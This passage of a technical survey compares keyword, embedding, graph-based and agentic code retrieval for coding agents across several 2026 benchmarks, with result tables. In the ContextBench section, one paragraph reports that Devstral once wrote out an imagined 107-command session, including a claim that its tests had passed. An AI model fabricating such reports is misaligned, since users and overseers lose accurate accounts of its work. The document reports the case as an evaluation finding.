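Ordinary retrieval accounts for nearly all of the gain. The drafts added less than two points, but even a query containing the true answer was only about 2.4 points better than the first search.

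Drafts can help more when the query is plain English. Xue and colleagues had a language model read each description of a change and write the identifiers, file names and code skeleton it expected to find. They added this text to the query and ran BM25 over whole files. These are the nDCG@10 scores:

| Queries | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with the added names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified statements | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
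| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

BM25 with the added names beat embeddings on the original query in all four groups, though the difference is statistically significant only in the first. The same additions helped the embedding model far less, and additions without identifiers made no difference. So the original queries had mainly lacked names that BM25 could match. However, these popular projects may have been in the language model's training data, and its predictions about a company's private code would probably be worse.

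### From code search to real issues

Traditional tests of code search ask for a piece of code that matches a description. An issue seldom describes the code that has to change, so good results on those tests may not carry over. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-Bench*, measured the difference with three levels of task:

- Level 1 combines existing code-search tests, with about 173,000 queries.
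- Level 2 has 5,061 issues and pull requests from 632 repositories, and the retriever must find the chunks that the human fix edited. There are about ten per query.
- Level 3 has 2,580 queries and also counts helper functions, tests, documentation and other code that is useful for making the change, about 41 chunks per query. To label these, an agent attempted each task, and language models voted on whether the code it had opened was relevant.

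The second and third levels come from SWE-bench and similar collections. The team split the code at syntactic boundaries and discarded queries that revealed the answer, including 68 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. One Django issue included the module, the line range and the exact line to change.

| Retriever, nDCG@10 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.347 | 0.130 | 0.205 |
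| bge-m3 | 0.238 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| SweRankEmbed-Large | 0.454 | 0.224 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.203 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained further | 0.630 | 0.328 | 0.502 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B's scores fell by more than two-thirds from the first level to the second, and its top 100 chunks contained only 48% of the code to be edited. Part of the drop comes from the measure, because a perfect score on an issue with ten correct chunks requires ranking all ten at the top. But the measure cannot explain the whole drop, because BM25 scored only 0.119 on the issues from SWE-bench Verified, which average fewer than three correct chunks each.

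SweRankEmbed-Large, which was trained to match issues with code, scored well below Qwen3-Embedding-8B on traditional search but slightly above it on issues. The last row shows the Qwen model after Zhang and colleagues trained it further on 53,301 pull requests from other repositories. The extra training raised its scores on the second and third levels but lowered its score on the first, which suggests that finding the code to change is partly a different skill from finding code that fits a description.

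The original Qwen model's score on the second level fell from 0.203 to 0.172 when a language model rewrote the issues as the brief requests a programmer might type. The rewriting removed irrelevant template text, but it could also remove names and details that identified the right code.

The broader context of the third level helped an agent resolve more issues. Zhang and colleagues let the agent read only labelled code, either just the code to be edited or the broader set. On SWE-bench Verified, it resolved 62% of the issues with the code to be edited, 69% with the broader set and 73% with free access. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, the rates were 23.3%, 39.5% and 42.0%. A retriever that finds every line to be changed can therefore still miss code that the model needs.

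### Following calls, imports and inheritance

Much of this surrounding code is relevant because the program connects it to the faulty code, even though it shares few words with the issue and does not resemble it in meaning. To find such connections, a tool parses each file into a syntax tree and turns files, classes and functions into the nodes of a graph. Each edge records a relation, such as one function calling another, a file importing a module, or one class inheriting from another.

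In the greeting program, a keyword search for `greeting` finds the function of that name. Following the call graph one step forwards leads to `find_user`, which contains the crucial `return None`, and one step backwards leads to the caller, `show_homepage`. But the graph has no route from `greeting` to `guest_name`, the function the fix needs, unless other code connects them. The graph contains only calls that the faulty program already makes, and the fix may require a new one.

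The number of nodes also grows quickly with each step. If every function has ten neighbours, two steps can reach a hundred functions, most of them irrelevant. *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits this growth by expanding only from the matches of the agent's own keyword searches. It gives each edge a confidence score, discards low-scoring edges and adds only the highest-scoring neighbours to the search results. On LocBench, a test of finding the code relevant to an issue, it placed the right files in its top five 13.9 percentage points more often than the strongest competitor. With fixed instead of tuned settings, the lead was 11.8 points.

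Hu and colleagues also prove that, for the same sequence of searches, adding neighbours cannot lower recall. This is true almost by definition, because the results still include everything the keyword search found. Precision can fall, and the proof does not cover what the model does with the extra code.

### A structural index inside a coding agent

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better retrieval leads to better answers by switching an index on and off in SuperCoder, a coding agent made by their own organisation. The index combines a graph of function calls with embeddings and BM25. The agent could search the index with a question or look up a function's callers and callees. With the index off, it lacked these two tools but still had grep, and everything else stayed the same.

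Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 91 Go, Java and Python issues three times in each set-up. It also attempted them in OpenCode, a different agent that searches with a fast version of grep. An attempt counts as a location success if at least one of the first five files the agent itself turned to needed editing.

| | Index on | Index off | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location success | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
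| Issues resolved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Average turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |

The index nearly doubled SuperCoder's location success and raised its resolve rate by about eight points, and both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.003 for the resolve rate). But OpenCode found the right files far more often than SuperCoder did without the index, so part of the gain may be due to SuperCoder's poor use of ordinary search. With the index, SuperCoder did better than OpenCode on both location and resolve rate, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.080 and 0.087). The experiment also turned all three search methods on or off together, so it does not show how much the call graph contributed.

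Finding the right file often failed to produce a fix. On the Python issues, the index raised location success from 42.4% to 82.9% but the resolve rate only from 45.5% to 47.6%. Location success rose most for fixes to three or more files, which fits Bhola and colleagues' suggestion that a structural index is most valuable for changes that span several files. But the resolve rate for those fixes rose by only 6 points, compared with 11 for fixes to a single file. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern agrees with the oracle experiments, in which edit locations helped much less than a reproduction test.

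Other comparisons of graphs with embeddings are less direct. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) found that embedding retrieval was more accurate but slower than graph retrieval, and recommends graphs mainly for following dependencies.

### A graph of code blocks

A graph can also describe the inside of a function. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (Seddik, Seddik and colleagues, 2026) takes 115,000 Python functions from a collection of programming questions and answers and records how blocks such as loops and conditions nest. The system uses embeddings to retrieve the function or block that best matches the query, then removes one branch so that the rest fits the query as closely as possible.

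They tested the system on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short, self-contained Python problems. The problems aren't part of a repository, so retrieval supplies examples from elsewhere. The table gives the average percentage of problems that five open models solved.

| Retrieved text | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Question and answer, by BM25 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| Question and answer, by embeddings | 50.0 | 32.2 |
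| Function, by BM25 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Function from the graph | 52.8 | 41.8 |
| Block from the graph | 55.0 | 48.2 |
| Solution selected from all of the above | 59.8 | 60.6 |

Most of the retrieval methods lowered scores on MBPP. StarCoder2-7B, for example, solved 46% of the problems without retrieval and 17% when it received questions and answers chosen by embeddings. Blocks from the graph were the best single source and helped four of the five models on both tests, but they lowered DeepSeek-Coder-7B's score from 70% to 68% on HumanEval and from 56% to 47% on MBPP. Seddik and colleagues suggest that this model never learned to use additional context effectively.

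The last row shows the largest gain, but only part of it comes from retrieval, because the model in effect had six attempts instead of one. For this row, the system collected a solution from every method, including the one without retrieval, discarded those that crashed, and chose the one whose embedding was closest to the task's. Commercial models gained much less and sometimes did worse with retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4 already solved 96.3% of HumanEval without retrieval, which left little room for improvement.

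### Which retriever wins on which task

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, compared keyword, embedding and structural retrieval on the kinds of request that arise while programmers work. The benchmark contains 427 samples from 25 repositories, each frozen as it stood before the relevant change. In 345 of them the retriever must find particular files:

- 106 samples describe a code change and ask for the related tests.
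- 80 give a reviewer's comment on one file and ask for the other files needed to address it.
- 101 give the output of a failing test and ask for the source file at fault.
- 58 show one edit and ask which other files it affects.

The remaining 82 have no correct file and test whether a retriever returns nothing when it should. The structural retriever is a repository map modelled on the one in Aider, a coding agent. It ranks files by their paths, the names they define and the references between them.

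The table shows recall among the first 20 files and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct file. A retriever that always ranked the first correct file fourth would have an MRR of 0.25.

| Retriever | Recall, all tasks | MRR, all tasks | Recall, failing tests | MRR, failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.703 | 0.234 | 0.797 | 0.165 |
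| Repository map | 0.633 | 0.216 | 0.837 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.631 | 0.238 | 0.505 | 0.083 |
| Jina, 0.5B | 0.482 | 0.191 | 0.261 | 0.061 |
| BM25 | 0.445 | 0.152 | 0.493 | 0.164 |

No retriever was best on every task. The repository map had the highest MRR on failing tests, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B had the highest on finding related tests. The small Jina model had the highest MRR on review comments but was the worst of the five on failing tests. On the effects of an edit, an embedding model from Perplexity had the highest MRR, but Qwen3-Embedding-4B had the highest recall.

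The output of a failing test usually identifies the test but seldom the code at fault. In such cases, embedding models often rank the visible test files above the code, whereas the map can follow references from the tests to the source. In two samples from Gin, a web framework, both Qwen models missed the faulty source file, while the map found it in its top 20. But for a login failure in the web server Caddy, the Perplexity model ranked the right file first and the map missed it.

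However, Gin supplies 88 of the 345 samples, and the map's score depends heavily on a few such projects. When every repository counts equally, the map's MRR drops from 0.216 to 0.130, slightly below BM25's 0.134, so its success with failing tests may not hold for other projects.

Most of the text in a relevant file is irrelevant to the task. In the three tasks for which Qin and Xie have line-by-line labels, the relevant passage was typically 27 lines long and made up 4.7% of its file. When they filled 8,000 characters with the chunks ranked highest by the best embedding model, only about 2% of the lines were relevant. Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the highest recall for files but ranked fourth at selecting the right lines.

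### Combining rankings

Since the methods fail on different queries, a system can run several and merge the results. It cannot simply add the scores, because a BM25 score of 15.4 and a cosine of 0.8 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each file's position in the rankings:

$$s(f)=\sum_{m}\frac{1}{60+r_m(f)}$$

Here $r_m(f)$ is the rank of file $f$ under method $m$. The constant 60 keeps a single first-place rank from deciding the outcome. In the overflow example, suppose BM25 ranks the documentation page `warnings.md` first and the faulty source file `stats.py` eighth, while embeddings rank them thirtieth and second. Then `warnings.md` scores 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 and `stats.py` scores 1/68 + 1/62 = 0.0308, so `stats.py` ranks higher.

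Qin and Xie merged the rankings of Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the repository map on the 287 samples of the first three tasks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rose to 0.271, from 0.230 for the best single method, and recall rose from 0.707 to 0.733. On failing tests, recall reached 0.880, higher than either method alone. For finding related tests, however, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a higher MRR than the merged ranking.

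Choosing the best method for each query would be better still, but Xue and colleagues found no way to predict which method that would be. They tried classifiers, language models as judges, and a router whose test they had specified in advance, and all failed. A fixed fusion of BM25 and embeddings beat either method alone on the development queries, and it also beat embeddings alone on 539 queries they had set aside for a single final test.

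## Letting the model search the repository itself

One-shot retrieval has to succeed with its first query, whereas in *agentic search* the model can use the results of each search to choose the next. It receives the issue and a few tools, typically grep and a command that prints part of a file. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit.

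### One bug, step by step

In Django, a database field can have a fixed list of choices, each with a readable label. Django then generates a method that returns the label, so a field called `status` gets `get_status_display()`. One issue in SWE-bench Verified complains that Django overwrites this method when the programmer has written their own version. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, describe how an agent found the cause:

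1. It read the issue, which calls the method `get_FOO_display()`, and listed the files in the repository.
2. It searched the folder `django/db/models/` for the pattern `get_.*_display`. The results included `fields/__init__.py` and `base.py`.
3. It opened the first file around the matching lines and saw that Django attaches the generated method to the class without checking whether one already exists.
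4. The generated method relies on code in `base.py`, so the agent followed it there and read that code briefly.
5. It decided that it had seen enough. The fix was to attach the method only if the class does not have one yet.

The whole run took 37 actions. The second step worked because the issue used nearly the same name as the code. The fifth step was the model's judgement, and nothing confirmed that it had read every relevant file before it stopped.

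### What the extra steps buy

If a one-shot search misses the lines that contain a bug, the model has to answer without them. An agent can search again, using a different word or names it found in earlier results. RepoCoder's second search also uses new names, but it takes them from a draft that may be wrong, while an agent takes them from the repository's code.

Most of the input tokens in this approach come from rereading, because each command's output stays in the context and the model processes the whole context again at every step. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 averaged 20 actions and 178,000 input tokens per issue. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 46 actions and more than a million input tokens, nearly six times as many tokens for a little over twice as many actions.

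In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how much the loop adds. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to find the files a fix must change. The table gives the model's file-level F1, in percent, on 300 Python issues from SWE-bench Lite and 300 issues in seven other languages from Multi-SWE-bench Flash.

| Search | SWE-bench Lite | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
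|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| One embedding search | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| Agent, first round of searches only | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agent, up to ten rounds | 67.3 | 53.4 |

The first two rows overstate how well one-shot retrieval works, because Lasbordes and colleagues took the top ten files and used the answer key to remove the wrong ones, which no real system could do. The agent still did better, partly because it wrote two short queries of its own instead of searching with the full text of the issue. It made barely more searches with ten rounds available than with one (2.06 against 2.00). The later rounds helped mainly because the agent opened the candidate files and checked them before answering. In SWE-Explore, another comparison of search methods, exploration also did better than classical retrieval.

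### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (2026) compares the code that agents retrieve with a gold context, so it can separate failures to find the relevant code from bad fixes. Resolve rates do not distinguish the two. The benchmark has 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. Its team started with 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They removed duplicates and kept the difficult tasks, which few agents had solved or whose fixes touched many files or distant parts of the repository.

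Experienced developers annotated the gold context by starting from the human fix and tracing the functions, classes and data it depends on. They aimed to include all the necessary code and nothing else, and each issue took about 40 minutes. To check the result, the team had GPT-5 try to fix the issue five times using only the annotated code. If at least one attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed anything redundant and the two agreed on a final version. If all five failed, two more developers annotated the issue from scratch, and then all three agreed on a version. Some gold contexts may therefore never have led to a successful fix.

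The average gold context has about 460 lines across four files. An issue can have more than one correct fix, but in a comparison of two different working fixes for each of 82 issues, the gold contexts overlapped by 95% on average. Fixes with a completely different design might share less.

#### Five agents with the same model

Five agents ran with GPT-5 on a subset of 500 issues. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only ordinary shell commands. SWE-agent and OpenHands add special tools for viewing and editing files, and Prometheus builds a graph of the repository. Agentless uses embeddings and follows a fixed sequence, choosing files first, then functions, then lines to edit. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the lines it had used, and this list was scored for recall and precision against the gold context.

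| Agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 51.2% |

Plain shell commands gave the highest precision for files by a wide margin, and the highest recall for lines. Three of the elaborate agents found slightly more of the right files but also listed many more wrong ones, which *ContextBench* calls a sign of over-engineering. Three of the four elaborate agents had higher resolve rates than mini-SWE-agent, but only by two to four points. Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of that size between runs of a single agent.

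Prometheus resolved the most issues of the five, though it had the lowest precision. Listing some irrelevant code evidently did not prevent it from writing good fixes, and mini-SWE-agent resolved fewer issues despite its precise list.

#### Four models with the same agent

The second comparison kept mini-SWE-agent and varied the model. The last column shows the share of gold code that each model opened during its search but left out of its final list.

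| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved | Search steps | Lines per step | Opened but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% | 5.9 | 119 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 53.0% | 14.4 | 30 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 36.4% | 7.6 | 26 | 43% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 40.2% | 22.2 | 12 | 44% |

*ContextBench* concludes that models favour recall over precision. At the line level, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 favoured precision. GPT-5 read a lot of code in a few large pieces, while Devstral 2 read many small pieces. Claude reread code more than any other model. On average, 71% of the code it opened in a step was code it had already seen.

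The two models with higher recall also resolved more issues, and *ContextBench* treats recall as a predictor of success. A comparison of four models cannot show that finding more code causes more fixes, because a stronger model may be better at both searching and programming. It would then resolve more issues even if every model received the same code. To test for a cause, researchers need to change what one model can find, as Bhola and colleagues did by switching an index on and off.

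*ContextBench* also suggests that Devstral may have seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, which would make its results less reliable. In one run, before it had received any output, the model wrote out an imagined session of 107 commands in a single reply, including a report that its tests had passed.

#### Code that agents read but do not use

If an agent opens 80 of 100 gold lines and lists 60 of those 80 as code it used, it has dropped a quarter of the needed code it found. By this measure, the four models dropped between 18% and 44%. *ContextBench* interprets the drop as a failure to use the code. But the lists are self-reported, and a model may omit a line that influenced its fix, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

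The individual cases are more convincing. One involves an issue about Django ignoring a time zone setting for several types of database. OpenHands searched for the name of an SQL function that only the MySQL code uses, so all the matches pointed to MySQL. It had seen the folders for SQLite and Oracle in a directory listing, and it even reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it fixed only MySQL. It also read the class the database types share, then bypassed the property Django normally uses for time zones.

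Other failures began when the system didn't retrieve code it needed. While fixing a bug in the web library requests, Prometheus read two methods of a dictionary class but not the constructor. Its fix passed the constructor a type of value it cannot accept, and 26 tests failed. On a Django issue about two models sharing a table name, Agentless chose ten files but missed the one that produces the error message. Its later stages looked only inside those ten files, so it could not recover. An agent free to search again could have looked up the error code, E028.

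### Text search and embedding search inside an agent

An agent can search with grep, an embedding index or both. The choice may matter less than in one-shot retrieval because the model can try again after a bad search, but a tool poorly suited to the model still wastes time.

Lasbordes and colleagues compared the two in small trained agents, using a semantic search tool called colgrep, which comes from LightOn, the company where several of them work. Instead of one vector per chunk, colgrep stores a vector for every token. For each token in the query it finds the most similar token in the chunk, and it adds up these similarities:

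$$s(q,c)=\sum_i \max_j \; q_i\cdot c_j$$

$q_i$ is the vector of the query's $i$-th token, and $c_j$ is the vector of the chunk's $j$-th token. One decisive line in a long function can therefore still affect the score.

The training had two stages. First, the small model imitated search sessions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Steps that found a new correct file counted fully in this stage, steps that found only irrelevant files counted 0.3, and errors or repeated commands 0.05. In the second stage, the model practised on its own and received a reward equal to its F1 for files, with a penalty for sessions without a search or a proper submission. A separate copy went through the same training with grep. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, again as F1 in percent:

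| Tool | Files, SWE-bench Lite | Files, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | Classes, Lite | Functions, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 63.8 | 50.2 | 45.1 | 25.1 |
| colgrep | 67.3 | 54.0 | 33.1 | 9.5 |

Semantic search was better at finding files, but grep was much better at identifying the class or function within them. An exact name can pick out one function among several similar ones. colgrep also accepts exact patterns, but the trained model rarely used that option.

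Training removed most of the difference between colgrep and grep. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, colgrep's lead for files was 17.0 points before training, 11.7 after the first stage and 3.8 after the second. Much of the original lead was therefore due to the untrained model's poor use of grep.

An issue from GitHub's command-line program shows how text search can lead an agent to the wrong file. A user complained that `gh pr checks` printed nothing when a pull request had no automated checks. The issue also contained another message, "no open pull requests". The grep agent searched for those words, found them in the code for a different command and submitted that file. The colgrep agent searched using a description of the problem and opened the right file.

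The semantic agent also needed fewer steps. In versions that Lasbordes and colleagues trained to keep searches short, it used 29% fewer tokens per search session, and the time on a CPU fell from 36 to 20 seconds. On a GPU, the time saving was only about 11%. These times exclude building the index. Semantic search also transferred better to new programming languages. Using only Python in the first training stage, instead of many languages, lowered file F1 on the seven other languages by 2.1 points with colgrep and 14.9 points with grep.

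All the trained models have fewer than two billion parameters, while the models in commercial coding agents are far larger. A large model can often predict which names the code will contain, and Xue and colleagues found that adding such predictions to the query was enough for BM25 to outperform embeddings.

Large models may also ignore an index when they have a simpler option. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could use both an embedding index and ordinary file commands. In early runs, the agent skipped the index whenever an issue named specific files, so the tester had to instruct it to query the index first. This made the comparison possible but forced the agent to search in a way it would not have chosen.

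### Questions about a repository

Answering questions about a repository tests search and understanding without the difficulty of writing a fix. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 260 questions about 26 lesser-known Python repositories for *SWE-QA-Pro* and dropped those that strong models could answer from memory. Their agent had no index, but it could search for keywords, view parts of files and run a few read-only commands. A second model scored each answer out of ten on each of correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning.

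Exploring the repository raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score from 27.7 to 40.7 out of 50. Its correctness score rose from 3.3 to 7.3, but relevance hardly changed, from 8.7 to 8.9, because the answers written without any code were already on topic but mostly wrong. GPT-4o gained 6.5 points, half as much as Claude, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.6. Models that use the tools badly benefit little from access to a repository. The average gain is also larger than it would be for questions about famous projects because of how the questions were selected.

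*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two complete designs on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. The first was an agent with an embedding index, a file reader and a view of the folder structure. In the second, which had no index, a planning agent delegated most of the exploration to a helper that searched with text commands in a separate context and returned only a summary. This is meant to keep irrelevant search results out of the planner's context.

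Across four models, the agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the delegating agent 46.2%. The agent with the index did better with every model, by 50 points with Gemini 3 Flash but by only 6 to 11 points with the other three. Each correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 without it. A language model graded the answers and largely agreed with three engineers who checked 800 of them.

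Delegation was responsible for many of the failures, so the experiment does not show that embeddings beat grep. In 41.8% of the delegating agent's failed answers, the planner and its helper did not manage to pass on or combine the findings, and the planner usually gave a confident answer anyway. Without these cases, the delegating agent's failure rate would have been 20.0%, slightly below the 21.9% of the agent with the index. Some of those questions might have failed for other reasons, but delegation could account for much of the gap between the two agents.

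The agent with the index failed differently. In about half of its failures it never found the right code, despite an average of 12.6 tool calls, and in another 17% it read the right file but misunderstood it. The questions were also about fixed copies of the repositories. In a project that changes every hour, an index can return code that no longer exists, while grep always reads the current files.

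### How far a study of conversations carries over

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) has a title that is relevant to this debate, but it tested search over long chat histories, not code. Agents answered 116 questions about these histories, such as when something happened or what the user preferred. When search results went straight into the context, grep beat embedding search in all ten combinations of model and agent.

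This advantage may not carry over to code. The answers were often exact dates, numbers or phrases, which suit text search, and Sen and colleagues warn that code may be different. The advantage also varied within their paper. In a second experiment, which repeated the test with the full chat histories, embedding search was ahead in five of nine combinations.

The effect of the surrounding software seems more likely to also apply to code. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one agent and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Codex saved search results to a file instead of showing them directly, GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. The model then had to take another step to read the results, and it often failed to do so. A comparison of search tools can therefore depend on how each tool presents its output.

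### What makers of coding tools report

Companies that sell coding agents have tested these methods on their own products, but each has an interest in defending its design. Cursor, whose code editor maintains an embedding index, reported in November 2025 that adding semantic search made its agent's answers 12.5% more accurate. According to its documentation, the baseline was grep alone, the questions were about codebases, and the gain was largest in projects with at least 1,000 files. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues instead found that the index's lead shrank as repositories grew, although their comparison also involved delegation.

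Cursor's test on real users found much smaller effects. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code overall, and 2.6% more in large projects, when the agent had semantic search. According to the record of a 2026 talk at the conference AI Engineer Europe, dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common without it. Many requests don't need semantic search, which would dilute any benefit. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a similarly modest effect in the company's own agent, with tasks taking 2% less time and no change in quality.

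Other developers have abandoned embedding indexes. jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)* (2025) presents a former Augment engineer's account of the team's experience with an agent that once led the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. In jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025), an employee of Cline, which also makes a coding agent, argues that code has enough structure for a model to explore it directly. According to another part of the AI Engineer record, early versions of Claude Code also used a local embedding database, but its developers replaced it with agentic search. These accounts explain design decisions but don't include a controlled comparison like Cursor's.

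### When the familiar names disappear

An agent that already knows a project can search for the right name immediately. Chen and colleagues tested how much agents depend on this by changing the repositories in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They made four kinds of change:

- They reworded the issue but kept its meaning.
- They renamed files, classes, functions and variables. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.
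- They changed the order of definitions within files.
- They rewrote the code around the bug in a different style, leaving the bug in place.

For the renaming, a translation layer showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back to the old ones, so the original program still ran. For the other changes to the code, the team ran the tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug was still there.

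All the models used mini-SWE-agent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs that models had seen them in training, and the others attempted all 500.

| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, all changes | Actions, original | Actions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
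| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and every model took many more actions. Chen and colleagues classified the extra actions of two models and found that 82% and 84% were spent exploring the repository, which included running small experiments as well as searching and reading. The rest were spent on editing and testing. DeepSeek explored the most and had the smallest drop in success.

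Most of the drop in success came from changing the names in the code. Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately in three models, and renaming alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue while keeping the same information lowered it by 2 points in one model and made no difference in the other two.

For the bug in `get_FOO_display()`, the extra work went into finding the code. The changes had renamed the folder `django/db/models/` to `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/` and given the generated method a name ending in `_label`. The agent listed files, searched both code and tests, and read configuration files to confirm that it had found the right place. It submitted the same fix as before, but after 217 actions instead of 37.

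Memory is a plausible explanation, because more than 65% of the benchmark's issues showed signs of leakage into each model's training data. But some of the loss could also come from the new names being misleading. Any programmer can infer from the name `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the class has something to do with database queries. Misleading names would also slow down a developer who had never seen Django.

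To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to 110 issues that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes, and needed only 8% more actions with them. If bad names were the main problem, they should have hurt performance here too. But 17.3% is only 19 issues, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and it covered only one model. If familiarity is the main cause, agents will need more searching on a company's private code than their benchmark results suggest.

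## How much relevant code is enough

Retrieving more code usually finds more of the relevant code, but the first experiments on SWE-bench showed that this does not always help models. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the median issue was 140 words long and came from a project with almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, far too much for the models of the time. A program ranked the files with BM25 and added them to the prompt up to a length limit. Raising the limit brought in more of the files that the true fix edits, yet the models resolved fewer issues. They did better when they received only the edited files.

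Those models are obsolete, and newer ones handle long inputs far better. But the results of two 2026 experiments that revisited the question seem to conflict. Missing code did more harm than irrelevant code in one, while in the other, the search method that more often found the right file led to fewer fixes.

### What successful agents read

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores the search for code separately from the fix. It has 848 issues from 203 projects in ten programming languages, about two-thirds of them in Python. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

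ContextBench relied on developers to mark the necessary code. Zhang and colleagues instead used what agents had read in successful runs. For each issue, they took at least two successful runs by strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the lines that every run had opened. If one agent read lines 40 to 80 of `parser.py` and another read lines 60 to 100, lines 60 to 80 are kept. A language model then added a few passages that seemed essential even though only some runs had read them, and the team checked the results by hand.

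These core regions average 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, although the fix itself edits only 1.4 files. The average gold context in ContextBench is less than a third as long, at 460 lines. Some of the difference may be because the two benchmarks contain different issues, but agents also read more than they need. If two agents print the same long file to look at one function, the whole file becomes core. The core regions therefore show what successful agents looked at, and probably overestimate how much code a fix requires.

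### What the searchers found

Each search method had to return the five regions it ranked most relevant. All the search agents used GPT-5.4. To check whether better search leads to more fixes, Zhang and colleagues took 150 of the issues, hid everything in the repository outside the five regions, and had mini-SWE-agent write a fix from what remained. They ran this test with both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the last column gives the average of the two resolve rates.

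| Searcher | Core files found | Line precision | Line recall | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core regions (oracle) | 92.3% | 100% | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 52.3% | 19.4% | 50.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64.0% | 53.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 59.8% | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 64.5% | 48.9% | 17.9% | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 12.9% | 29.5% | 3.3% | 45.3% |
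| AutoCodeRover | 28.0% | 68.0% | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 54.0% | 64.2% | 19.1% | 44.7% |
| AweAgent | 68.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF, an older keyword formula | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| Embeddings | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 23.3% |
| BM25 | 7.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

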